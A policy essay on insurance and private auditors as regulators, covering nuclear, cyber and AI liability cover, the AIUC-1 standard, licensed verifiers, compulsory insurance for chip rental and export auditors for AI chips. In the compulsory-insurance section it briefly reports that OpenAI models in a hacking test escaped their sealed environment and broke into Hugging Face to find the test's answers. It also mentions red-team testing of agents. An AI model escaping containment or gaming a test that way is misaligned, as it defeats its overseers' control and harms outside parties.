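The insurers also have unusual power, because an operator that one of them refused would have great difficulty finding another. A plant must carry liability insurance, and only one pool sells it. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC has also required each site to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, currently at least $1.06 billion. Only one company, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this cover.

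According to Trout, serious safety incidents in the nuclear industry have fallen by more than a factor of ten, in large part because of insurers. Three sets of inspectors work in the same plants, so there is no good way to tell how much each contributed. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the cover then available. They raised the limit to $160 million that year, and prices rose only modestly.

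The insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government estimate was one in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But at that rate, a hundred reactors would have had about ten serious accidents in the following forty years, and Three Mile Island remained the only major accident in the pool's claims history through 2018, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the risk.

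Private insurers' coverage for nuclear accidents has not kept up with inflation. They offered $60 million in 1957, equivalent to $546 million in 2019 prices, but their limit in 2019 was $450 million. Most of the available money now comes from the reactor owners' shared liability.

### Cyber insurers and the questionnaire

Cyber insurance covers the costs of attacks on a company's computers, such as restoring data and compensating customers. For years insurers judged applicants largely by long annual questionnaires about their security. An applicant could answer carelessly or lie, and its defences could change soon after it signed.

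Insurers protected themselves mainly by covering less. *Courting Disaster* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2021) describes how insurers kept coverage limits artificially low because the risk was hard to judge, and how competition was making those limits harder to maintain. Most policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, which keeps an insurer solvent but gives it less reason to prevent a large attack.

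The usual measure of how an insurer is doing is the loss ratio:

loss ratio = claims paid ÷ premiums earned

In 2017 two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. American cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was 32.4% that year, according to figures from insurance regulators that Trout cites. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. The 32.4% figure excludes losses that fell on other kinds of policy. Insurers of any kind bore less than a third of NotPetya's total cost, which was about $10 billion.

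Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, as criminals made heavy use of ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, and the pandemic sent staff home to work on computers their employers were not ready to protect. Insurers quickly raised premiums. They also came to agree on some safeguards that clients must have, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers for signs of an intrusion. Many insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on the questionnaire, sometimes with the help of cloud providers that already hold much of the information.

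Loss ratios have since returned to about their pre-pandemic level. The new safeguards may have helped, but Trout attributes the surge mostly to the pandemic, in which case ratios would have fallen anyway. A loss ratio also falls when insurers raise prices or exclude expensive losses, even if clients suffer just as many attacks. The figures show that cyber insurance is profitable, but are only weak evidence that it makes companies more secure.

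Cyber insurers have sometimes made security worse. After an attack, an insurer may provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written account of the client's mistakes could help people who sue it. The client is then less likely to fix what went wrong. Trout concedes this point to the sceptics and thinks only changes in the law, such as rules that force companies to disclose breaches, will solve the problem.

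Attackers also adapt. When one company improves its defences, they may move to a less protected company, and a safeguard that stops this year's attacks may not stop next year's.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue believe insurers have better information than government agencies and more reason to use it. Agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and their staff earn no more for regulating well. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it, cut its premiums by more than the measure costs the client, and win business from competitors.

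Abraham and Schwarcz are the best-known sceptics. According to Trout, they point out that one insurer's spending on prevention can benefit its competitors. If an insurer pays an engineer to make a factory safer, another can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having paid the engineer. Insurers that expect this will spend less on prevention. The sceptics also do not regard leaving clients to pay part of each loss as regulation, since the client is uninsured for that part.

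The two sides disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a company without insurance could pay for the damage. If the warehouse company could have paid for a $10 million fire, it would have bought the sprinklers without any insurance. An insurer that required them would only be undoing the carelessness its own policy had encouraged. If the company could not pay, as in the example, compulsory insurance would make a fire less likely than it was without insurance. The sceptics think the first situation is much more common.

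Fire insurers fit the optimistic view fairly well, though the evidence is historical and nobody has measured the effect properly. Nuclear power supports that view more strongly because the insurers use their own engineers and their ratings appear to track safety. But the law requires plants to buy the cover, the insurance pool has no competitor that could take its clients, and government inspectors also visit the plants. The nuclear case is therefore little evidence of whether insurers could replace a regulator.

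The record of cyber insurance mostly supports sceptics of insurers as inspectors. Many insurers compete for the same clients, and for a long time they saw little of those clients' security and kept their own exposure small. Continuous scanning partly answers the objection because it lets insurers check some of what clients tell them.

Studies of pollution insurance show a similar split. Insurance has sometimes made clients more careless about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about rare and expensive accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Trout concludes that insurers specialising in one industry, especially mutuals, get the best results. Even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

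### When the forbidden customer is a good risk

Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument depends on the insurer wanting what the public wants. A fire insurer keeps more of the premium if its client has no fire, and the neighbours benefit too. Sanctions and export controls, however, are meant to keep a particular customer from getting something, no matter how safely that customer would use it.

A hypothetical insurer makes $150,000 a year, after claims and costs, from covering a well-run data centre. The owner secretly rents chips to a company that export rules forbid it to serve. That company's work does not make a fire or flood more likely, so the insurer expects no extra claims and would lose $150,000 a year by dropping the data centre. A $1 million fine for insuring it would make dropping it worthwhile only if the insurer put its chance of having to pay above 15% a year.

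The insurer could add a clause that cancels cover for any breach of export rules, as the P&I clubs did for Iranian oil. But the insurer could then refuse a claim if it discovered a breach afterwards, so it would have even less reason to look for one beforehand. The clause would also worry a chip renter less than a tanker owner. A tanker could have a spill on any voyage, while someone who rents chips for three months to train a model may have finished long before anything goes wrong.

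The insurer and the government sometimes want the same thing. A company that insures chips against theft and BIS both want to know whether the chips are still in the building, and checking serial numbers would help both. But if the owner quietly sells the chips to a smuggler, there has been no theft, and the insurer receives no claim unless the owner falsely reports them stolen.

A government could give insurers a direct stake by requiring exporters to buy a bond, which the insurer would have to pay out if the chips were diverted to a forbidden user. The insurer would have a good reason to vet the buyer before issuing the bond, but much less reason to keep checking afterwards. Unlike a fire, diversion may go unnoticed for years, and an insurer that discovered it would be producing evidence for a claim against itself. The government would therefore still need someone else to check on the chips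 after the bond was issued.

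## Insurance for AI developers and data centres

Banks rarely lend billions of dollars against an uninsured building, so insurers already have some influence over whether a data centre gets built. But they ask mostly about storms, fires and power cuts, and have little reason to ask who will use the chips. Separate policies cover the harm that AI models do to other people. Their insurers look more closely at the models, but much of the industry is withdrawing from this market, and the largest AI developers have far less cover than the claims against them. Neither kind of insurance gives insurers much influence over access to compute today. Several proposals would give insurers or other private verifiers more power over AI developers, and a law could in principle extend that power to chip rental.

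### What data-centre policies cover

One policy usually covers damage to a data centre during construction. Once the site is running, other policies cover fire, flood, storms and machinery breakdown, along with the income the owner loses during repairs. Standard property policies leave out slower problems such as heat stress and water shortage, according to *The big deal about data centers*, an article by Blum and Lederer for the credit-rating company Moody's. Outages without physical damage are also hard to insure. A broker at Howden said that in 18 months of searching he had found only three insurers close to a solution (*US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*, The Business Times, 2026).

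Developers buy this insurance mainly because lenders require it. Blum and Lederer call it a prerequisite for financing, and the insurance broker Amwins says the policies are usually structured around the loans. Typically, a developer borrows to build the data centre with its power and cooling systems, and a technology company signs a long lease and pays for the servers. The developer's lenders therefore insist on cover for the building, while the tenant has more freedom over how to insure the chips. Amwins expects more projects to finance the building and chips together.

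Swiss Re, a reinsurer, expects annual insurance premiums for data centres to grow from $11 billion to $24 billion by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. Global aviation insurance, by comparison, brings in about $5 billion a year. S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates that a single site can now hold $20 billion to $30 billion of insurable property, but the largest insurance packages cover about $8.5 billion.

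Dozens of insurers may share one of these packages. The broker Aon raised the capacity of its data-centre programme to $5 billion in July (Aon, 2026), but *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November that up to half the value of the largest campuses may still be uninsured. Lenders are pressing for other sources of money. *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (Singh) describes plans for catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for a data centre or group of them. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

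Some of the gap in cover is deliberate. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* say technology companies can object to the price of full cover and carry much of the risk themselves. Companies that can absorb their own losses don't have to accept an insurer's conditions.

### What these insurers ask about the chips

According to Amwins, underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk, look closely at a data centre's exposure to flood, wildfire and earthquake. They also look closely at its grade from the Uptime Institute, which rates data centres from I to IV on how well they keep running when equipment fails. A site at the upper end may promise 99.995% availability, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. Underwriters also worry about lithium batteries that operators place close to the chips, since a battery fire could spread to the most expensive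 equipment in the building.

Amwins's guide covers chips mainly as equipment that would be costly to replace. If a tornado destroyed several sites in the same area, the price of new Nvidia GPUs might rise sharply, while a typical policy allows for a rise of no more than 10%. The guide does not cover who rents the chips or what they compute. However, it is a broker's guide, and the actual policy wording may contain at least one relevant term, a sanctions clause.

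A clause widely used in the London insurance market releases the insurer from paying a claim if the payment would expose the insurer to sanctions. Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 chips worth $200 million and rents them to a customer in Shanghai in breach of American export rules. A fire then destroys the chips. The clause applies only if paying the Malaysian owner would expose the insurer to sanctions. If the owner is not on a sanctions list, the payment might well be lawful despite the illegal rental.

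A stricter clause that cancelled the policy for any breach of export rules would still be a weak deterrent. If the chance of such a fire is one in a thousand each year, losing the cover costs the owner an average of $200,000 a year, while the rental brings in almost $88 million at $2 per chip per hour. The owner's bank might take the clause more seriously, because a single breach would leave its collateral uninsured. The bank could then check the customers itself by demanding regular reports on them.

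### The retreat from AI liability

Most businesses have liability insurance written before generative AI was common. These policies often neither include nor exclude AI, a situation insurers call silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) may come from such policies, according to an industry study summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

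Insurers are now trying to remove cover for AI risks. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available across the American market in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, CSIS reports. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is especially broad. It excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. Insurers are also narrowing cover less visibly by revising definitions and adding application questions, according to the law firm Fenwick.

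A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Ordinary liability policies still tend to cover bodily injury and property damage caused by AI. But the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy and found some cover in only 22 of the 112 combinations.

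Insurers have two main reasons to be wary. First, past losses are a poor guide to future ones. An Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer false information cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Second, insurance works best when clients' losses are unrelated, but many companies rely on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

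Trout thinks the industry makes too much of the missing loss data, because every new risk lacks a history and an AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear plant. This argument is convincing for a customer-service chatbot that anyone can try, but less so for the most capable models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restricted access to them. Trout's main worry is that the technology may change faster than insurers can learn about it.

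### Specialist insurers and the AIUC-1 standard

A few insurers have moved in the other direction. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees a target with the client, such as an error rate, and pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers up to $25 million of losses from faulty AI output or breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover.

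AIUC requires certification against its own technical standard, AIUC-1, as a condition of insurance. The standard, launched in 2025, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The agent's operator should limit which payment tools it can use and how much it can pay out, and keep a record of every transaction. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The test report lists the failures, the fixes and the results of a second test.

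Other tests look for harmful advice, deception and bias. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several that an outside party must repeat at least every three months, which is a clear improvement on the annual questionnaires cyber insurers used for years.

The standard's weakness is that interested parties control the process. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that AIUC has good reason to be strict because it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself.

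A more basic limit for a government interested in compute is that AIUC-1 applies to a finished agent. A company could hold a valid certificate for an agent that handles refunds while renting ten thousand chips to train an unrelated model.

### Developers rich enough to go without

CSIS's claim that an uninsurable activity is close to forbidden fits smaller AI companies. Large customers want proof of insurance before they sign a contract, and insurers want safeguards before they issue a policy, so these companies adopt the safeguards. Trout, Dattani and Kvist base much of their argument in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* on this sequence. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC.

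Lack of insurance has not stopped leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while it faces claims in the billions. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. Developers can also pass risk to customers. For example, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business at the fees that business paid over the previous twelve months. Large customers accept such terms because few other companies sell frontier models.

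Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can buy reinsurance and spread costs over time, but its managers answer to the company they would be checking, and Trout concludes that captives lack the independence to restrain their parents. He also expects smaller competitors, which can't afford captives, to pay very high premiums or go uninsured. If insurance ever limited who could train large models, it would probably limit start-ups first.

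Trout prefers a mutual insurer that the AI companies own together, like the one that covers clean-up costs at American nuclear plants. No single member would control the board, and each could lose money if another were careless. The mutual could improve safety by charging reckless developers more or requiring better security, but American antitrust law would not let it turn a company away without a clear rule for doing so.

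### Licensed verifiers

Another group of proposals relies on licensed private inspectors instead of insurers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety goals and AI developers must pay for oversight by government-licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version, in which developers that accepted a private body's oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private body would assess the company as a whole, because developers change individual models almost every week.

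The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, has turned his approach into model legislation, with inspectors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Connecticut enacted a version in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five IVOs in a pilot starting in July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, and a certificate will count in a company's favour if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio would make courts presume that a certified company is not liable for the kind of harm the IVO checked for. A plaintiff could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence that the company had acted badly on purpose, misled the IVO or hidden a serious risk it discovered later.

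The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. An earlier draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, required an inspection every six months, and set fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would also help insurers, who now have no trusted outsider to tell them how dangerous a frontier model is.

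Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and competition for clients pushed them towards generous ratings. If certification also protected developers from lawsuits, they would have even more reason to look for a lenient verifier and little reason to reduce risks the certificate didn't cover.

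CSIS replies that IVOs would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies in this way, and the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar IVO staff from working for the companies they inspect or owning shares in them. Fathom paid for the CSIS research. Ball's scheme also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Weil answers that governments would use verifiers because they lack technical expertise, but would need much of that expertise to spot a lenient verifier.

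The Gujarat experiment supports Weil here, since auditors there filed many false reports even though they, too, could lose their certification for doing so. Legislators could add the remedies tested in Gujarat, including random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, to an IVO law while keeping its basic design. Random assignment would be harder with only five licensed IVOs and a handful of developers, but repeat tests of the same AI model should be fairly easy.

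None of these measures makes an IVO's approval a condition of getting chips. Under the federal bill, a developer that failed an inspection would have to deal with officials and face fines, but its cloud provider could keep supplying it.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would have insurers do the verification. Every frontier developer would have to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and the government would check only that the insurers were solvent and behaved properly. An insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, but if those experts passed a dangerous developer, the insurer would have to pay the resulting claims. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights publicly would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer.

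An earlier scheme by Trout (2024) ties the charge more directly to compute. Developers that train models above a certain level of effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, would have to join a national insurance programme. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on its effective compute and risk. The fee would somewhat discourage very large runs and give the programme a record of the runs that developers declared.

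Critics doubt that anyone can price these risks without a history of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and priced cover for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can charge more where evidence is thin, which would reward developers for making their models easier to evaluate. But insurers can also refuse to offer a price, as many are now doing. If a law requires cover that nobody will sell, the insurers' refusal in effect bans the activity, even though no official decided to ban it. Trout proposes a joint underwriting company, through which the state more or less forces insurers to offer the cover together.

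Catastrophic loss is a much larger problem. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer that such a disaster would bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premiums would not reflect the worst risks. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public officials in charge of the risks that premiums leave out. Developers could also share liability for each other's disasters, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act.

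He adds that precautions against ordinary claims also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Better containment would have prevented that break-in and would help against much worse ones. His argument seems right for accidents, but it doesn't apply where the danger is the customer, such as a foreign military that trains a model carefully and keeps it well contained.

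Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which a separate company holds investors' money as collateral. The AI developer pays the investors regularly, and they lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The money is set aside from the start, whereas an insurer only promises to pay. But the investors would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe and would need someone to estimate how likely it is.

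*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, concludes that dedicated AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on data, standards and monitoring. Such limits would be at least twenty times the $50 million that AIUC now offers.

### An incident database and a federal backstop

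CSIS wants to fix the shortage of data first. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, run a database of AI incidents modelled on one in aviation. Pilots send that system tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. AI companies would get similar protections when they report routine failures, while a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

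For catastrophic losses, CSIS proposes a layered federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches possible amounts. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-financed fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would back both.

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worry about uninsurable AI is exaggerated. Insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that a database would help that market develop sooner, and that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cope without it.

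The case for the database is persuasive, since it is cheap and has support even from scholars who doubt that insurers make good regulators. The case for the backstop is weaker. A government promise to cover the worst losses can make companies less careful, even if the government never has to pay. CSIS tries to limit this by putting industry money at risk first. It also acknowledges that an AI disaster would be harder to define than a reactor accident, since one faulty model might cause small losses at thousands of companies, and it wants Congress to settle the definition in advance.

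Neither measure would reveal much about who is using compute. A hospital might report that its AI system invented a diagnosis, but a data-centre owner who rented chips to a forbidden customer has had no accident to report and would be unlikely to disclose the rental. A backstop could still give officials some influence if Congress offered it only to developers who accepted conditions on their compute, but CSIS does not propose this.

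### If a law required insurance to rent a large cluster

Suppose Congress bars American cloud providers from renting more than 5,000 advanced chips to any customer that has less than $500 million of liability insurance. A start-up wants 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, the job uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rental costs $54 million.

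The legal duty to refuse falls on the cloud provider, which can't give the start-up access to chips without proof of insurance. The insurer may decline to cover the start-up for any reason or none, but its decision matters only because the provider needs that proof. To prevent forgery, the insurer could send the proof straight to the provider, much as P&I clubs confirm a tanker's cover directly to the flag state. If the insurer cancelled the policy halfway through the job, it would have to notify the provider, which would then stop the work.

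Before agreeing, the insurer would probably look at the size of the planned run, the start-up's protection against hackers, its methods for containing models under test, and its plans for release. The provider could confirm how much compute the start-up used. But the law requires the insurance before training begins, so the insurer would have no finished model to test and would have to judge the start-up by its promises and any earlier models.

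The insurer would also check the owners' names against sanctions lists to protect itself, but it would have little reason to investigate them further. If the start-up is a front for a Chinese company but has excellent security and no plans to sell anything to the public, it is less likely to be sued than an honest competitor with a million users, so an insurer concerned only with claims might charge it a lower premium.

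It is also hard to decide how much cover to require. A $500 million requirement would be ten times what AIUC offers and more than OpenAI reportedly has, so it would shut out most start-ups, including harmless ones. Specialist insurers could provide $50 million, but if a model did $5 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only 1% of it. The start-up might cover the remaining $450 million of the larger requirement with a catastrophe bond. If investors wanted 5% a year for the risk, that would add $22.5 million a year to the cost of a $54 million rental. Weil responds to complaints about cost by arguing that a developer who can't afford the premium should slow down or change course. That is fair if the price reflects real danger, but much of it might reflect how little insurers know about the risk.

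Timing is also a problem, because any harm comes after the start-up has finished its 90 days of training and downloaded the model. Congress could require the insurance to continue for as long as anyone uses the model, but the provider could no longer enforce that by withholding chips, unless the start-up came back for more.

A customer that no insurer would accept could try several other routes:

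| Route around the refusal | What would close it |
|---|---|
| Find a less careful insurer | Minimum checks that every approved insurer must make |
| Set up a captive | A rule that an outside insurer must carry most of the risk |
| Rent 4,000 chips from each of three providers | A shared record of large customers |
| Buy the chips | The same insurance requirement for owners |
| Rent from a provider abroad | Agreement with other governments, or conditions on the export of chips |

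A captive insurer would appeal mainly to large developers. Splitting a training run across data centres would slow it down, because chips in separate data centres exchange data more slowly. Renting chips abroad would be simplest for most customers with $54 million to spend. No treaty requires data centres worldwide to ask customers for proof of insurance, as ports must ask tankers. Congress could instead require insurance from anyone who offers a large model to American users, wherever they trained it. That would cover a foreign company with customers in the United States, but not one that trained a model for its own government.

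## Accredited private auditors for exported AI chips

BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year to find out who has an exported item and how they are using it. These checks have to cover every kind of controlled export, and a single BIS officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In March 2026, Aarne and Grunewald proposed in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that private inspectors take on much of this work for AI chips and chipmaking machines. Importers would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that, for about $2.5 million a year per million chips, these firms could detect a chip's diversion within six months 95% of the time.

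The cost would be tiny compared with the price of the chips even if it were several times the estimate. The 95% figure is much less certain, because it holds only if most of the chips are in large data centres and a company hiding a diversion cannot fool the inspector.

### How many chips have been smuggled

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

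Epoch made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it added up the chips in smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, because many were newer and faster models. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second estimate starts from reports of dozens of dealers selling banned chips in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and got 700,000. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of all diversion has been discovered, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

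Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch acknowledges that possibly none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Even so, the second case is encouraging for proposals to use auditors, since a stock count was enough to find the gap.

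*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Epoch's figure for that year, 169,000, falls within this range, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch borrowed part of its method from the CNAS paper. Grunewald co-wrote both that paper and the auditor proposal.

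Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

BIS is poorly placed to find these chips itself. Aarne and Grunewald think it probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips, and its enforcement budget has not grown in real terms. According to Parisa Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, the Commerce Department's inspector general also found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and is making changes.

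### How an export auditor would work

Under the proposal, a Malaysian company that wanted 10,000 advanced chips for a new data centre, for example, would choose a BIS-accredited audit firm. The firm would write a plan for checking the chips, which BIS would have to approve. After the chips arrived, the firm would visit without a fixed schedule, check that the number of servers matched the records, and pick a few at random for closer inspection. If it found evidence of a violation, it would report to BIS, which would decide what to do.

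BIS could impose this requirement by making an auditor a condition of an export licence, or by creating a licence exception that lets a company skip the licence application if it uses an approved auditor. Importers would probably prefer the exception, because they would get their chips sooner in return for accepting inspections. The exception could also cover more exports now, because in November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

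Aarne and Grunewald would let several kinds of company apply for accreditation, including the big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers, and start-ups created for the purpose. The firms would compete on price while meeting BIS's standards. No such system existed when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026, although some individual export licences already require a private verifier.

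An importer could not easily avoid the auditor by buying chips elsewhere. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The auditor's incentives are a bigger worry. The importer would choose and pay the auditor, and that arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, but an auditor might make every visit on time and still inspect carelessly. Competition could make this worse. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that compulsory audits created demand from smaller companies with little reason to want one, and that smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors met that demand.

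BIS could counter this by repeating some inspections itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Repeating a fifth of the proposed visits would take 168 checks a year for every million chips, equal to about 11% of the number BIS makes now. That may well be a better use of its few inspectors than visiting sites nobody else has inspected.

### What the 95% depends on

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. If the chance is the same each month, then:

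chance within six months = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^6

To have a 95% chance of catching a diversion within six months, auditors would need about a 39% chance of catching it each month. At that rate, catching a diversion would take about two and a half months on average.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so an annual cost of $2.5 million works out to about $3,000 per inspection. That is a small budget for a visit that may involve a flight, a day or two on site and a written report, though a firm with local staff could probably manage it. Aarne and Grunewald put the total at about 0.005% of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip and an inspection cost of $2.50 per chip per year.

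A 39% monthly chance is high for 70 visits, because the auditors would have to reach sites holding about 390,000 of the million chips every month, or roughly 5,600 chips per visit. This would happen if, for example, the chips were split equally among 178 data centres and auditors picked 70 at random each month. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, always with 70 visits a month.

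| Number of sites and what a visit reveals | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---|
| 178 equal sites, and a visit always reveals the diversion | 95% |
| 178 equal sites, and a visit has an even chance of revealing it | 73% |
| 1,000 equal sites, and a visit always reveals it | 35% |
| Any number of sites, and the owner can fool every visit | 0% |

If the chips were spread over more sites, auditors could compensate by making more visits. With 1,000 sites, they would need about 393 visits a month to get back to 95%. At the same price per visit, that would cost $14 million a year, or only about 0.03% of what the chips cost.

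The averages mostly reflect large data centres, which hold most of the chips and would be visited most often. Epoch estimates that five American technology companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. These companies have too much to lose to sell chips to smugglers. A small company that opened last year is much more likely to do so, but under this schedule an auditor might not reach it for years. BIS could fix this by approving only plans that send auditors to risky customers more often, whatever their size.

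Money helps little if the owner can fool the inspector. The 95% figure comes from multiplying six monthly chances together, which assumes that each visit is independent of the others. But if a company's fake servers fool the auditor on the first visit, they will probably do so on the second. More visits would catch a careless smuggler sooner but might never catch a well-prepared one, so what auditors do on site matters more than how often they visit.

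Detection also has to lead to recovery of the chips or a meaningful penalty. By the time an auditor reports that 5,000 chips are missing, they may have been running in China for months, and anyone is unlikely to get them back. Losing future chip supplies would be a severe penalty for a real cloud company, but not for a shell company created for a single deal. In one case that Epoch lists, chips that cost $180 million sold for about $230 million in China, enough to make closing the company afterwards worthwhile. Checks on who owns the buyer would have to stop sales to such companies in advance.

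### Why not use government inspectors

If inspections cost so little, BIS could in principle do them itself. Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that around 18% of AI compute is outside both the United States and China. That share is roughly 4 million H100 equivalents, and probably fewer chips, since the newest models count for more than one. Under Aarne and Grunewald's assumptions, auditing 4 million chips would take about 3,400 visits a year and cost $10 million. BIS would have to make more than twice as many checks as it does now, but the cost would be about 2% of the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency.

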